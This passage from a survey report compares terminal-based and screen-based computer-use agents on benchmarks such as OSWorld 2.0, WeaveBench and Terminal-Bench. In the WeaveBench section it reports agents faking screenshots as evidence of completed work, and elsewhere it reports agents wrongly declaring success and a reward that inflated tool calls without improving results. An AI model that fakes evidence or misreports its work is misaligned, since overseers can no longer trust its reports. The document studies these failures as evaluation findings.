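*Mind the Gap* (2026) helps explain why office work is hard for agents. It gave two coding agents a standardized Microsoft Office exam, with an hour for each task. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 53.0%, against a community reference score of 95.5%. Their code almost always ran, but they lost marks on details such as the exact name of a style, a color value, the layout of a chart or the timing of an animation. Zhou and colleagues' terminal agents had similar trouble with default values in desktop programs.

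Neither test included a screen agent, so the scores cannot show whether looking at the page would have helped. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) let terminal agents also call screen controls as a tool, but access to the screen was not enough for harder professional work. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 37.2% of the 47 easiest tasks, 19.0% of the 42 in the middle group and none of the 20 hardest.

### Workflows that take people more than an hour

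The best agents have little room left to improve on short desktop tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% as of August 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces these short tasks with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the originals.

In one workflow, the agent files a travel expense claim. It must read the rules in a PDF, collect receipts from an email account, match them to charges on a bank website and find the employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by an AI model that knows only certain facts.

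To make such tasks repeatable, the team built its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. The verifiers give partial credit through an average of 27 checkpoints per task, all based on the final state rather than the order of the steps. AI judges decide about 12% of the total score, and programs decide the rest. The team had two people complete each task, then ran several agents on it to look for correct work that earned no credit and for ways to earn credit without doing the work.

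All the agents received screenshots and had up to 500 steps. Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of workflows with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. Agents therefore typically passed about half the checkpoints but seldom all of them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

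The researchers concluded that agents could generally click and write code well enough, but failed because they forgot a requirement in the instructions, missed a message that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted without checking. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. The researchers based these conclusions on reading one run per model, and they did not report how many failures each cause produced. Dong and colleagues classified 122 genuine failures on other benchmarks, and they too found more errors in planning and checking than in carrying out actions.

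A purchase-order task shows how the same job can go wrong through either interface. The agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook while new instructions arrived in a chat. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying XML and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked mostly through the visible application and left the workbook's structure intact, but missed one approval.

Some failures did come from the screen. In one task, a travel site had a pop-up that kept moving, and by the time the agent had studied the screenshot and clicked, the close button had moved. A script that finds and presses the button in a single command might avoid this delay. But only six of the 108 tasks involve a display that keeps changing like this.

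These screen agents also did much of their work in code. *OSWorld 2.0* estimates that GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, API requests or file operations, and that Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between such work and using the screen.

### The same workflows through a terminal

In October 2026, Lu and colleagues at Microsoft Research and three universities reported how CUAWright, their terminal-only harness, performed on these workflows. To look at the screen, the agent runs one command to save a screenshot and another to load it into the model's input. To click, it runs a program such as xdotool. It can also control Chrome through the browser's debugging protocol, which gives software access to the contents of a page. The agent can keep notes and scripts in files, which remain available after the harness shortens the conversation.

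| Model and harness | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, published result | 13.9% | 47.5% | $16.1 |
| GPT-5.5, CUAWright | 25.7% | 63.2% | $10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, published result | 27.3% | 62.7% | $13.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, CUAWright | 27.6% | 67.9% | $4.4 |

CUAWright almost doubled full completion for GPT-5.5. For the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it left full completion essentially unchanged, but raised the partial score by about five points and cut the cost by more than two thirds. A little of that saving came from a price cut in August 2026, without which CUAWright would have cost $5.7 per task.

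Lu and colleagues did not rerun the published baselines. They also left out three of the 108 tasks, two because they lacked a GitLab server and one because their setup could not run it reliably. Counting all three as failures would lower GPT-5.5 to 25.0%, still far above its baseline, and Sol to 26.9%, slightly below its own. GPT-5.5's improvement is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

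The cause of the improvement is less clear. If GPT-5.5 already did most of its work in code with the original harness, CUAWright cannot have helped mainly by replacing clicks with commands. The new harness also changed what the model received after each step, how it stored information and how much text stayed in its history. Any of these changes could matter in tasks where agents tend to forget what they read an hour earlier.

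CUAWright also made some use of the screen. Sol sent mouse or keyboard input in 75 of the 105 tasks, though sometimes only to bring a window to the front. It fully completed 10 of the 30 tasks without such input (33.3%) and 19 of the 75 with it (25.3%). Lu and colleagues describe the success rate as significantly higher without screen input, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The agent also chose when to send this input, presumably on tasks that were harder to script.

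An experiment with file access is more informative, because it kept the model and most of the harness the same. When Lu and colleagues told Sol not to change files by command, full completion fell from 27.6% to 15.5% and the partial score from 67.9% to 55.5%. The prompt still let the agent read files, and the agent could save its work through an application's menus, although Lu and colleagues describe the change as removing the file system. The agent could no longer edit documents directly, write notes for itself or create scripts for later use, and the experiment does not show which of these losses lowered the scores most.

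With this restriction, CUAWright also scored well below the published baseline of 27.3%. A terminal apparently helps little if the agent may only use it to read files and operate applications. This fits the finding on business software, where one tool with unrestricted API access did as well as a full terminal. In both cases, the agent needed a direct way to change the data.

Sol saved at least one script in 89 of the 105 tasks and ran about a quarter of its scripts more than once. In the expense-claim task, it wrote a short script to open an email by its subject line and another to search the bank's transactions, then called them 13 times to match every receipt to a charge. It earned 88% of the credit in just under two hours. In another task, it had to find out why a research group's cloud computing bill was so high. It read the web pages as text, wrote a script that clicked a control by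 name, deleted the storage volumes that were running up costs and reported in the team chat. It got full credit without taking a screenshot.

Lu and colleagues found that adding a separate checker slightly lowered Sol's full completion, to 24.7%, and raised its median number of turns from 101 to 151, even though skipped checks may cause many failures. A planner wrote criteria for success, which were often inaccurate, and a verifier agent compared the work with them. In one slide-editing task, the agent made nearly all the changes, but the verifier repeatedly failed to reach a decision and the run used up its 300 steps without submitting anything. Working alone, the same model finished that task perfectly in 42 steps.

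Most of CUAWright's remaining failures also had little to do with the interface. GPT-5.5's most common problem was misreading the task, while Sol's was producing work that looked right but was not precise enough. Sol also put correct content in the wrong place more often than GPT-5.5 did. Lu and colleagues warn that direct changes to files and settings can be hard to reverse, and leave safeguards such as automatic rollback to later work.

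### Live websites

Lu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on two collections of web tasks. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Odysseys has 200 longer tasks, many of which require the agent to gather information from several sites.

| Tasks | Screen agent | CUAWright |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web, easy | 89.9% | 90.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web, medium | 81.0% | 86.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web, hard | 76.6% | 88.8% |
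| **Online-Mind2Web, all** | **83.4%** | **88.1%** |
| Odysseys, easy | 80.0% | 95.6% |
| Odysseys, medium | 58.7% | 78.3% |
| Odysseys, hard | 3.7% | 69.7% |
| **Odysseys, all** | **33.5%** | **77.5%** |

On these tasks, CUAWright is effectively a browser agent, since it writes code that reads and operates web pages. The comparison therefore shows the value of writing scripts and having access to a page's structure more than the value of a shell. It provides little evidence about websites that block automated browsers or draw their contents as an image.

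The scoring may also slightly favor CUAWright. An AI judge decides whether an agent has completed an Online-Mind2Web task, partly from screenshots. Lu and colleagues therefore instructed CUAWright to save screenshots at important points and log its actions, so the agent chose some of the evidence for its own success. The screen agent's score on this benchmark came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, not from a new run under the same conditions.

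In both collections, the screen agent fell further behind as the tasks became harder, as one would expect if small errors add up over many clicks. But its score fell so steeply on the hardest Odysseys tasks, to 3.7%, that a limit on steps or memory could also be responsible. In the OSWorld rerun, however, the screen agent beat the terminal agent by 4.5 points on tasks that involved several applications, even though those tasks took it the most steps.

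## What agents do when they have both interfaces

The matched comparisons mostly limited each agent to one interface. A hybrid agent has to choose an interface at every step, so its score also depends on how well it chooses.

Early hybrids looked promising. Bechard and colleagues report that in *Beyond Browsing*, a 2025 WebArena study by Song and colleagues, agents with APIs beat agents that could only browse, and agents with both did best. CoAct-1, a desktop system from the same year, had one agent operate the screen and another write Python and Bash, so that a script could replace a long chain of clicks. Later studies have found that agents with both interfaces often choose badly between them.

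### A terminal and a browser on ServiceNow

Bechard and colleagues gave one agent both a terminal and a browser and ran it on the same tasks as their single-interface agents. These are the success rates and costs per task for the 330 tasks on ServiceNow:

| Model | Browser agent | Terminal agent | Hybrid agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.4%, $4.49 | 73.6%, $0.78 | 72.1%, $3.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6%, $4.21 | 79.1%, $1.94 | 83.0%, $2.57 |

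With Sonnet, the terminal agent completed 55 tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent completed 51 that the terminal agent failed. An agent that always picked the right interface would have completed 89.1% of the tasks. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because some of the differences are due to luck. An agent that attempts the same tasks twice through the same interface will usually complete a few that it failed the first time.

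Sonnet's hybrid agent gained nothing from having both interfaces. It made 82% of its calls to the browser, although it was instructed to prefer the terminal for working with data. This figure overstates its preference for the browser, since a task usually takes more calls there than in a terminal. Even so, the agent used the terminal almost exclusively to create records, and the browser for nearly everything else.

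The browser was sometimes the right choice. The hybrid agent could impersonate another user through the menu, which the terminal agent never managed to do. To read a dashboard chart, it looked up the dashboard's address in a database table and then opened the page in the browser. But it also used the browser for sorting, filtering and catalogue orders, which the terminal agent did with far fewer calls. If the hybrid agent completed all ten impersonation tasks, it must have completed about 15 fewer of the other 320 tasks than the terminal agent.

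Opus's hybrid agent completed 13 more ServiceNow tasks than its terminal agent, and impersonation could account for up to ten of these. On GitLab and ERPNext, the same hybrid scored between the terminal agent and the browser agent. Most of the hybrid's advantage may therefore come from one type of task that a company could identify in advance. If a fixed rule had sent only the impersonation tasks to the browser, Opus's terminal agent would have reached about 82%, nearly matching the hybrid.

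Bechard and colleagues recommend such a rule but did not test one. They conclude that a hybrid is worthwhile if the model is good enough to choose well and enough of the tasks are easier in a browser. They analyzed only Sonnet's choices, so it is unclear whether Opus chose better or was just better at using the browser.

### Tools that agents leave unused

*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) added MCP tools to OSWorld's desktop tasks, so agents could either click or call a tool. Most models became more accurate and needed fewer steps. Models that called tools more often also tended to score higher. This might mean that agents should be pushed to use tools more, or only that stronger models are better at both choosing tools and finishing tasks.

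Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, examined this more closely with two small models from the Qwen3-VL-8B family. One writes out its reasoning before it acts and the other does not. The researchers ran both on 309 of the benchmark's tasks, five times with tools and five times without. At each step with tools, the harness offered the model up to 18 of the 120 tools, choosing those that seemed relevant to the application in use.

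| | Reasoning model | Non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the screen only | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Success with the screen and tools | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| Tasks in which it called a tool | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Tasks in which it wrongly reported success | 21.7% | 33.0% |

The last two rows describe the runs with tools. The same tools helped one model and harmed the other. Even the model that benefited called a tool in only 55 of the 309 tasks, and in only 23.9% of the 230 tasks that had a suitable one. Neither model called a tool in the tasks for the media player VLC, although 16 of those 17 tasks had a suitable one.

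The results by application suggest that tool calls explain only part of the change in scores. Neither model called any tools in GIMP, Thunderbird, VLC or Chrome, yet these four applications account for nearly half of the reasoning model's gain and about half of the other model's loss. Fan and colleagues attribute these changes to the altered prompt and to ordinary variation between runs. A list of tools can apparently affect how a model uses the screen even if the model never calls one.

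In LibreOffice Writer, by contrast, the reasoning model called a tool in about half the tasks. Its success rate fell from 51.3% to 45.2%, partly because it often gave the tools the wrong settings.

Fan and colleagues then trained the reasoning model with a small reward for each new tool call that ran without an error, whether or not the task succeeded. The share of spreadsheet tasks in which it called a tool rose from 3% to 33% within 23 training steps. But on 48 tasks held out from training, the model did not reliably complete any that it had failed before. Two other ways of encouraging tool use, one of which only added documentation to the prompt, also failed to improve accuracy.

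The calls ran but did not do what the task required. All 23 of the model's find-and-replace calls failed this way, as did all 16 of its calls to convert a file's format. The tool server still reported success, even when the search pattern had matched nothing. A model this small therefore needed to learn how to use these tools correctly, which was a bigger obstacle than reluctance to call them. Leading models may not have the same difficulty.

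A hybrid agent also has to decide whether to look at the screen after a tool returns its result as text. Fan and colleagues left out the screenshot after each successful call and kept only the last two screenshots instead of four. This cut input by about a third but lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. After they retrained the model under the same restrictions, it did about as well as the original on tasks outside its training set, at 53% of the input cost. However, if a tool wrongly reports success, the omitted screenshot may have been the only sign of the failure.

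*ToolCUA* (2026) trains an agent to combine the two kinds of action and gives it explicit rules in the prompt. Under these rules, the agent should rely on a tool's text result where appropriate, because some tools change nothing visible. It should also open PDFs on the screen instead of reading them with a text tool, and try something else if a tool keeps failing.

### An agent trained to mix the two

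The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, from a team at Alibaba in July 2026, describes an agent trained to switch between commands and screen actions. After each turn, the agent receives a screenshot and the output of any commands it ran. In the next turn, it can click, type, run a Bash command or send several actions at once.

| | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Commands as a share of all actions | 40.7% | 55.1% |
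| Tasks in which it ran a command | 92.0% | 98.2% |
| Actions sent in batches | 39.6% | 41.6% |
| Batches that mixed commands and screen actions | 11.0% | 20.3% |

The team thinks the agent used more commands on OSWorld 2.0 partly because more of those tasks involve merging files or processing data. The agent scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified. On OSWorld 2.0 it fully completed 13.9% of the workflows, slightly more than GPT-5.5's 13.0%, although GPT-5.5 had the higher partial score. The agent had both kinds of action when it earned these scores, so they do not show how much combining them contributed.

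The agent tends to use the screen when it needs an application's own controls or has to judge where something is, for example to move along a video timeline or zoom in on a small detail. It tends to use commands to search documents, convert files, repeat a calculation or check an exact property such as an image's dimensions. The team observed these tendencies in the agent's runs and did not program them as rules.

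Many tasks call for both interfaces. In one, the agent had to find a photograph of a particular city among many candidates. It wrote a script that combined the photographs into one large image, so it could choose by looking once instead of opening every file. It then returned to the screen to edit the chosen photograph and put it in a presentation.

The agent sends actions in a batch when it can predict what each will do. In one case it sent 21 actions in one batch to fill in an email and open the window for choosing an attachment, then stopped to look before going further.

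Another task was to score at least 100 in a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti, without using the browser's developer tools. The obstacles move too fast for an agent that has to send a screenshot to the model before every jump, so the agent wrote a program that read the screen and pressed the jump key by itself. It failed at first, partly because it looked for dark obstacles and the game switches to a night mode with light ones. The agent worked this out from screenshots and rewrote the program, which then made 50 jumps and scored 156.

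This example shows why the percentages in the table are hard to interpret. The agent launched the program with a command, but the program did all its work through the screen and keyboard. One command can also replace dozens of clicks, so commands that make up 55.1% of the actions could do much more than 55.1% of the work.

Before the team trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets a reward for succeeding, it favored Bash and often stopped without checking its work. In one task, it used a command to extract the text of a receipt and mistakenly recorded a "Cash Out" entry as income. After the training, it opened the image of the receipt and correctly recorded an expense.

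With training, the share of runs in which the agent changed something by command and then checked the result on the screen rose from 40.2% to 52.4%. The team describes this as using Bash as hands and the screen as eyes, and says it did not reward the combination directly. The agent also became less likely to wrongly declare success. But training changed many habits at once, so some of that improvement may have come from the agent checking its work more in general.

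### Tasks that need both interfaces

On most benchmarks, an agent can do well without ever using one of its interfaces. Li and colleagues collected comparisons in which agents with both interfaces scored only about three points higher than agents with the screen alone on OSWorld-MCP, and about four points higher than agents with the better single interface on MCPWorld, a similar benchmark. Li and colleagues built WeaveBench to require both interfaces.

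Each of its 114 tasks must involve more than one program and combine information or actions on the screen with changes made through commands or code. In one, the agent sees a spike of errors on a website's monitoring dashboard, edits the server's configuration file, and returns to the dashboard to check whether the errors have stopped. In another, it plays a desktop game to find a fault in how an object moves, then fixes the code. The best runs involved a median of 76 tool calls and 16 switches between the two interfaces.

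| Interface | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Commands only | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| Both | 22.8% | 33.3% | 35.1% |

All of these agents ran in OpenClaw. The results confirm that the researchers selected tasks that need both interfaces, but not that such tasks are common in ordinary work. The comparison also makes the screen-only agents look weaker than they are, because their screenshots filled the model's context window before the agents finished the tasks.

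GPT-5.5 did much of its screen work through the shell, even though it had separate tools for screenshots, clicks and typing. It took screenshots by shell command 2.2 times as often as with the screenshot tool, and used programs such as xdotool to control the mouse, keyboard and windows another 521 times. Screen work made up 33.9% of its operations when counting only the dedicated tools, and 62.9% when also counting shell commands that viewed or controlled the screen.

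CUAWright, the terminal-only harness, is built around this way of working. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the WeaveBench tasks with it, compared with 35.1% with Codex CLI and a set of separate screen tools. Lu and colleagues conclude that a single terminal tool is enough. This is consistent with the 2.6% result for commands only, because CUAWright's commands also let the agent see and operate the screen. An agent needs to do both on these tasks, but the result suggests that it does not need separate tools for them.

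The size of CUAWright's lead depends on whether the same standard applied to both harnesses. WeaveBench's AI judge examines the agent's actions as well as its final files and gives no credit if it finds faked evidence. When a judge looked only at the final files, GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw also passed 53.5% of the tasks, 20 points more than under the full rules. Lu and colleagues used an OpenClaw judge and the benchmark's published settings, but even a modest difference in strictness could change the gap considerably.

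Faked evidence and other shortcuts made up 35.2% of failures in OpenClaw runs by the three models in the table, the largest group. Agents that got stuck sometimes generated an image to pass off as a screenshot, although the rules allowed them to say they had skipped an item. Problems with seeing the screen caused under 4% of failures. Hu and colleagues' study of screenshot-based agents attributed 36.1% of failures to perception, but it used different tasks and failure categories.

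A separate manager can choose the interface, so that the choice doesn't depend on the agent's own habits. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a manager that cannot operate the computer itself. The manager defines one subtask at a time and sends it to an agent with either screen tools or command-line tools. A third agent, which can inspect the computer but not change anything, then checks the result. With Qwen 3.7-Plus, this raised the WeaveBench pass rate to 80.7%, from 51.8% for Claude Code working alone.

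These scores cannot be compared with other WeaveBench scores, because Ma and colleagues gave their agents administrator access to the machine. Their system also started each subtask with a fresh context and checked it independently. Either change could have helped as much as the choice of interface.

### What an agent's preference shows

Lu and colleagues cite *OSWorld 2.0* as evidence that leading models increasingly favor programmatic actions even when they are set up to work through the screen. GPT-5.5 did favor them, with the 78% share mentioned earlier, but Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly. The figures come from one run per model on each task and do not compare successive versions of a model, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

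The experiment's setup may also have encouraged GPT-5.5 to write code. The Claude models clicked and typed through Anthropic's screen tool, while GPT-5.5 had to write its mouse and keyboard actions as Python code. The format cannot be the whole explanation, because weaker models that also used it relied less on programmatic work.

The researchers also found that models with a settled way of working scored zero on fewer tasks. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%, compared with 45% for MiniMax M3, which switched most between the two styles. But MiniMax M3 was also a weaker model overall, and its failures may have caused the switching, since an agent that is failing has more reason to try something else.

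A model may favor one interface because it has had more practice with it. The WeaveBench results with different harnesses are consistent with this. Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of the tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but only 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, while GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% in Codex CLI and 14.9% in Claude Code. All four combinations offered both interfaces. Li and colleagues think each model's habits fit some tool formats and instructions better than others. If switching between two similar coding harnesses changes results this much, a model's preference for the terminal or the screen could also reflect its training.

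Fan and colleagues' experiment is the most direct evidence that an agent can prefer an interface without benefiting from it. A small reward made their model call spreadsheet tools about ten times as often, but the model completed no more of the held-out tasks. Anyone who observed only the trained model's choices might have concluded that the tools were helping.

Favoring either interface can also cause problems. Sonnet's hybrid agent wasted time and money on ServiceNow by working through menus it could have bypassed. Li and colleagues closely read 39 failed WeaveBench runs and attributed about a quarter of the failures to poor planning or poor choice of tools, including cases where agents kept writing scripts and didn't use the screen tools.

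An agent's preference for one interface is better evidence of what works if it develops while the agent is being rewarded for completing tasks, because this training discourages habits that do not work. During such training, Qwen-UI-Agent shifted from relying mainly on Bash to using the screen more, especially to check what its commands had done. This suggests that looking at the screen was useful on the tasks it trained on, even though the agent could already do much of the work by command.

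## How the gap has changed as models improved

Companies have since replaced most of the models in the matched comparisons, but the interface already seemed to matter less for the stronger ones. On business web software, the two small open-weight models did much better through a terminal than through a browser, while three of the four leading models did about equally well through either. If newer models continue this pattern, the choice of interface will affect success less and less. Screen agents have improved quickly, but most published scores come from tests of only one kind of agent.

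### Scores for screen agents

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) reports that the best model completed 12.24% of OSWorld tasks in 2024, compared with 72.36% for people, and that the best agents exceeded 85% on the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, by July 2026. In August, Yutori listed one agent at 90.2%. Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0% is better evidence of how well an agent can work from the screen, because the model had no accessibility tree and no separate channel for running code. That score comes from a single run with a 100-step limit.

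The 2024 and 2026 scores come from somewhat different tests. XLANG Lab repaired OSWorld after collecting about 300 reported problems, some caused by websites that had changed or begun to block automated visitors. The repairs must have raised scores a little, but they cannot explain most of the rise from 12% to 86%. They also affect the comparison with people, whose 72.36% score comes from the original tasks. Better coding may also explain some of the rise, since Epoch AI estimates that agents can do about 45% of OSWorld tasks wholly or largely with commands and scripts.

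OSWorld 2.0, with its much longer workflows, left more room for improvement. The following scores come from Steel.dev, a website that tracks published results.

| Model | Partial score | Full completion | Who ran the test, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | Benchmark team, June 2026 release |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Benchmark team, June 2026 release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
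| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, August release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not given | Google, August release, offline tasks, best of three runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | OpenAI, August release, offline tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, August release with modified tasks and grading |

Small differences between rows mean little because the testers used different releases and settings, but the overall rise is too large for that to explain. Three separate runs of Opus 5 produced similar partial scores: 70.6% from Anthropic, 68.3% from Snorkel AI (a company that helped create the benchmark) and 70.2% from the benchmark team on the offline tasks, which work without internet access. Full completion also rose, from 20.6% to about 32%, even without counting Fable 5.1's modified test.

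The newest scores come from another version, OSWorld 2.1. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model released in November 2026, gives partial scores on the offline tasks: 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 83.5% for Fable 5.1, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, about ten points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the same version. The gap looks like 17 points if Fable 5.2's score is compared with GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but GPT-6 Astra scored about seven points higher on version 2.1.

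OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, the test of professional work in which terminal agents can also call screen controls, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports 59.3% for the earlier model, so the new score is about 64.5%.

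### Scores for terminal agents

Terminal-Bench has a less continuous history, because its developers replace the tasks when models get too good at them.

| Version | Tasks | A leading score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2025) | 80 | Claude Opus 4, 43.2% |
| 2.0 (November 2025) | 89 | GPT-5.5 in Codex, 82.0% |
| 3.0 | not given | GPT-5.6 Sol, 34.4% |
| 4.0 | 66 | GPT-6 Astra, 57.9% |

The 43.2% that Terminal-Bench (2025) announced was the record for the first version at the time. According to Snorkel AI, the designers dropped easy tasks from version 2.0 to keep leading models' scores below 50%. Scores soon passed that level. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2*, an independent tracker, shows the record rising from 64.9% in late 2025 to 82.0% in April 2026.

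Scores fell again with version 3.0. Terminal-Bench reports 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 33.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 21.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. For version 4.0, the developers removed eight tasks and fixed 19 others. According to Terminal-Bench, two of the removed tasks had become too easy, models refused two, two had public solutions, and two had quality or compatibility problems.

These changes also affected how models compared with one another. In OpenAI's table for version 4.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 37.3% and Fable 5 scores 44.5%. Neither model was new, but Sol gained about three points and Fable 5 nearly eleven, so Fable 5 went from a tie with Sol to a clear lead. The new tasks may not explain the whole change, because OpenAI may have used different settings from Terminal-Bench's own runs. The table also lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.9%, Fable 5.1 at 55.8%, Opus 5 at 52.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 19.1%.

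Companies now also report results on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a related test of scientific work. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, GPT-6 Astra 68.1% and Gemini 4 Carbon 64.8%. OpenAI's launch post lists a lower score for GPT-6 Astra, 64.6%. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which would be about 74% or 77% depending on the baseline, and only the higher figure would put it ahead of Fable 5.2.

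### Why the scores cannot be subtracted

Claude Opus 5 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 68.3% on OSWorld 2.0 in Snorkel AI's run, but the OSWorld score includes partial credit, while Terminal-Bench counts only tasks that the agent fully resolves. Opus 5 fully completed 31.4% of the OSWorld tasks. Its OSWorld score is therefore 16 points higher than its Terminal-Bench score with partial credit and 21 points lower without it. Neither difference measures the effect of using a screen instead of a terminal, because the tasks have almost nothing in common. An agent might have to configure a network for Terminal-Bench and file an expense claim for OSWorld.

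Rates of improvement are no easier to compare, because partial scores start higher than full completion rates and tend to change less. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5's partial score was 1.2 times that of Opus 4.8, but its full completion rate was 1.5 times as high. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose by 20.6 points and the partial score on OSWorld 2.0 by 6.9, but this difference does not necessarily mean that terminal agents' lead is growing.

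Terminal-Bench's maintenance rules also hide some of the progress. Its developers may remove a task once every current model solves it in all five attempts, so a better model can score lower on a later version. The leading score fell from 82.0% to 34.4% in 2026 for this reason, even though models were improving.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, so Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and harness. In Codesota's April snapshot, GPT-5.4 in the ForgeCode harness scored 81.8%, about the same as its successor, GPT-5.5, in Codex (82.0%). OSWorld uses different harnesses, and its screen agents may do much of their work in code. Models have improved on both benchmarks, but determining whether the gap between interfaces has narrowed would require testing the same models on the same tasks through both interfaces.

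### The same tasks through both interfaces

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) cite two such comparisons in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*. One is their earlier study of software engineering, *Programming with Pixels*, presented at a conference in 2026. It found that the gap between screen-only agents and agents that could also use APIs had narrowed from one generation of Claude to the next. Software engineering is a demanding test for screen-only agents because so much of the work is text. But the agents with APIs could also use the screen, so the study measured what agents lose by having only a screen, not how screen agents compare with terminal agents.

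The other is *ApprenticeBench* (2026), from the AI company NeoCognition. Aggarwal and Welleck report that the strongest agents in it did at least as well through the screen as through APIs. They mention both results in passing and give no figures, so the size of the differences and the choice of tasks are unclear.

Aggarwal and Welleck's new experiment is more detailed and uses tasks from four competitions in embodied AI, the study of agents that perceive and act in physical surroundings. The competitions were held in 2026 at workshops of a computer vision conference. For each competition, they wrote a program that displays the surroundings on a screen and provides controls for acting in them, so an ordinary screen agent can take part by clicking and typing.

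In VLNVerse, the agent has to reach a place described in words, using buttons or keyboard shortcuts to move through a simulated building. In DialNav, it sees a panoramic picture of its surroundings and types questions to a guide, another AI model that knows the destination. In OpenSUN3D, it explores a three-dimensional scan of a room and marks the part a person would need to touch, such as a drawer handle. In MeViSv2, it reads a description of movement in a video and clicks the objects that match, and other software then traces their outlines from frame to frame.

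The agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with the same instructions and the same mouse and keyboard actions in all four competitions. They could send up to 16 actions at once and received a new screenshot after each batch. They finished first in OpenSUN3D, second in MeViSv2, third in DialNav and sixth in VLNVerse.

Aggarwal and Welleck also made the same operations available through a text API to test whether using the screen had limited the agents' performance. The two runs in each pair had the same model, inputs and available operations.

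| Competition | What the score measures | API | Screen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse | Runs that ended within three meters of the target | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| DialNav | Runs that ended at the destination | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| OpenSUN3D | Accuracy of the marked regions | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| MeViSv2 | Accuracy of the outlines, and of noticing when nothing matches | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

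Agents did slightly better through the screen in two competitions and through the API in the other two. Aggarwal and Welleck expect sufficiently capable agents to perform equally well through either interface, although one may be more efficient. The results fit that expectation, but three features of the experiment limit what they imply about ordinary computer work.

Most importantly, the researchers built the screens themselves, for tasks they wanted an agent to perform. Every operation had a working control, and the screen and the API offered exactly the same operations. The two seldom match this well in real software, as the impersonation tasks on ServiceNow and the missing desktop commands showed. The experiment shows that agents can click without losing much accuracy when everything else is equal, but it does not measure how often that is the case.

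The tasks also made little use of the API's main strengths, such as running a script to filter thousands of records. An agent looking for a drawer handle has to examine the scene whichever interface it uses.

Finally, Aggarwal and Welleck used a subset of each competition's validation tasks and give no margins of error, so a gap of one or two points could be due to chance. They write that they compared successive generations of Gemini Flash to see how the gap changes, but the table has only one pair of scores for each competition, so it cannot show whether the small gap was once larger.

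Other matched results on ordinary software show a similar trend, though for different reasons. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on OSWorld whether or not it could see the screen, and it got much further than GPT-5.4 with the same incomplete desktop commands. On OSWorld 2.0, the terminal-only harness CUAWright helped GPT-5.5 finish many more workflows but made almost no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. A good model can apparently compensate for the weaknesses of whichever interface it has.

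Both agents completed nearly 80% of the OSWorld tasks, and some of the rest are flawed. That left little room for either agent to score much higher than the other, so a near tie was likely even if one interface was clearly better for harder work.

### Better vision or a shared limit

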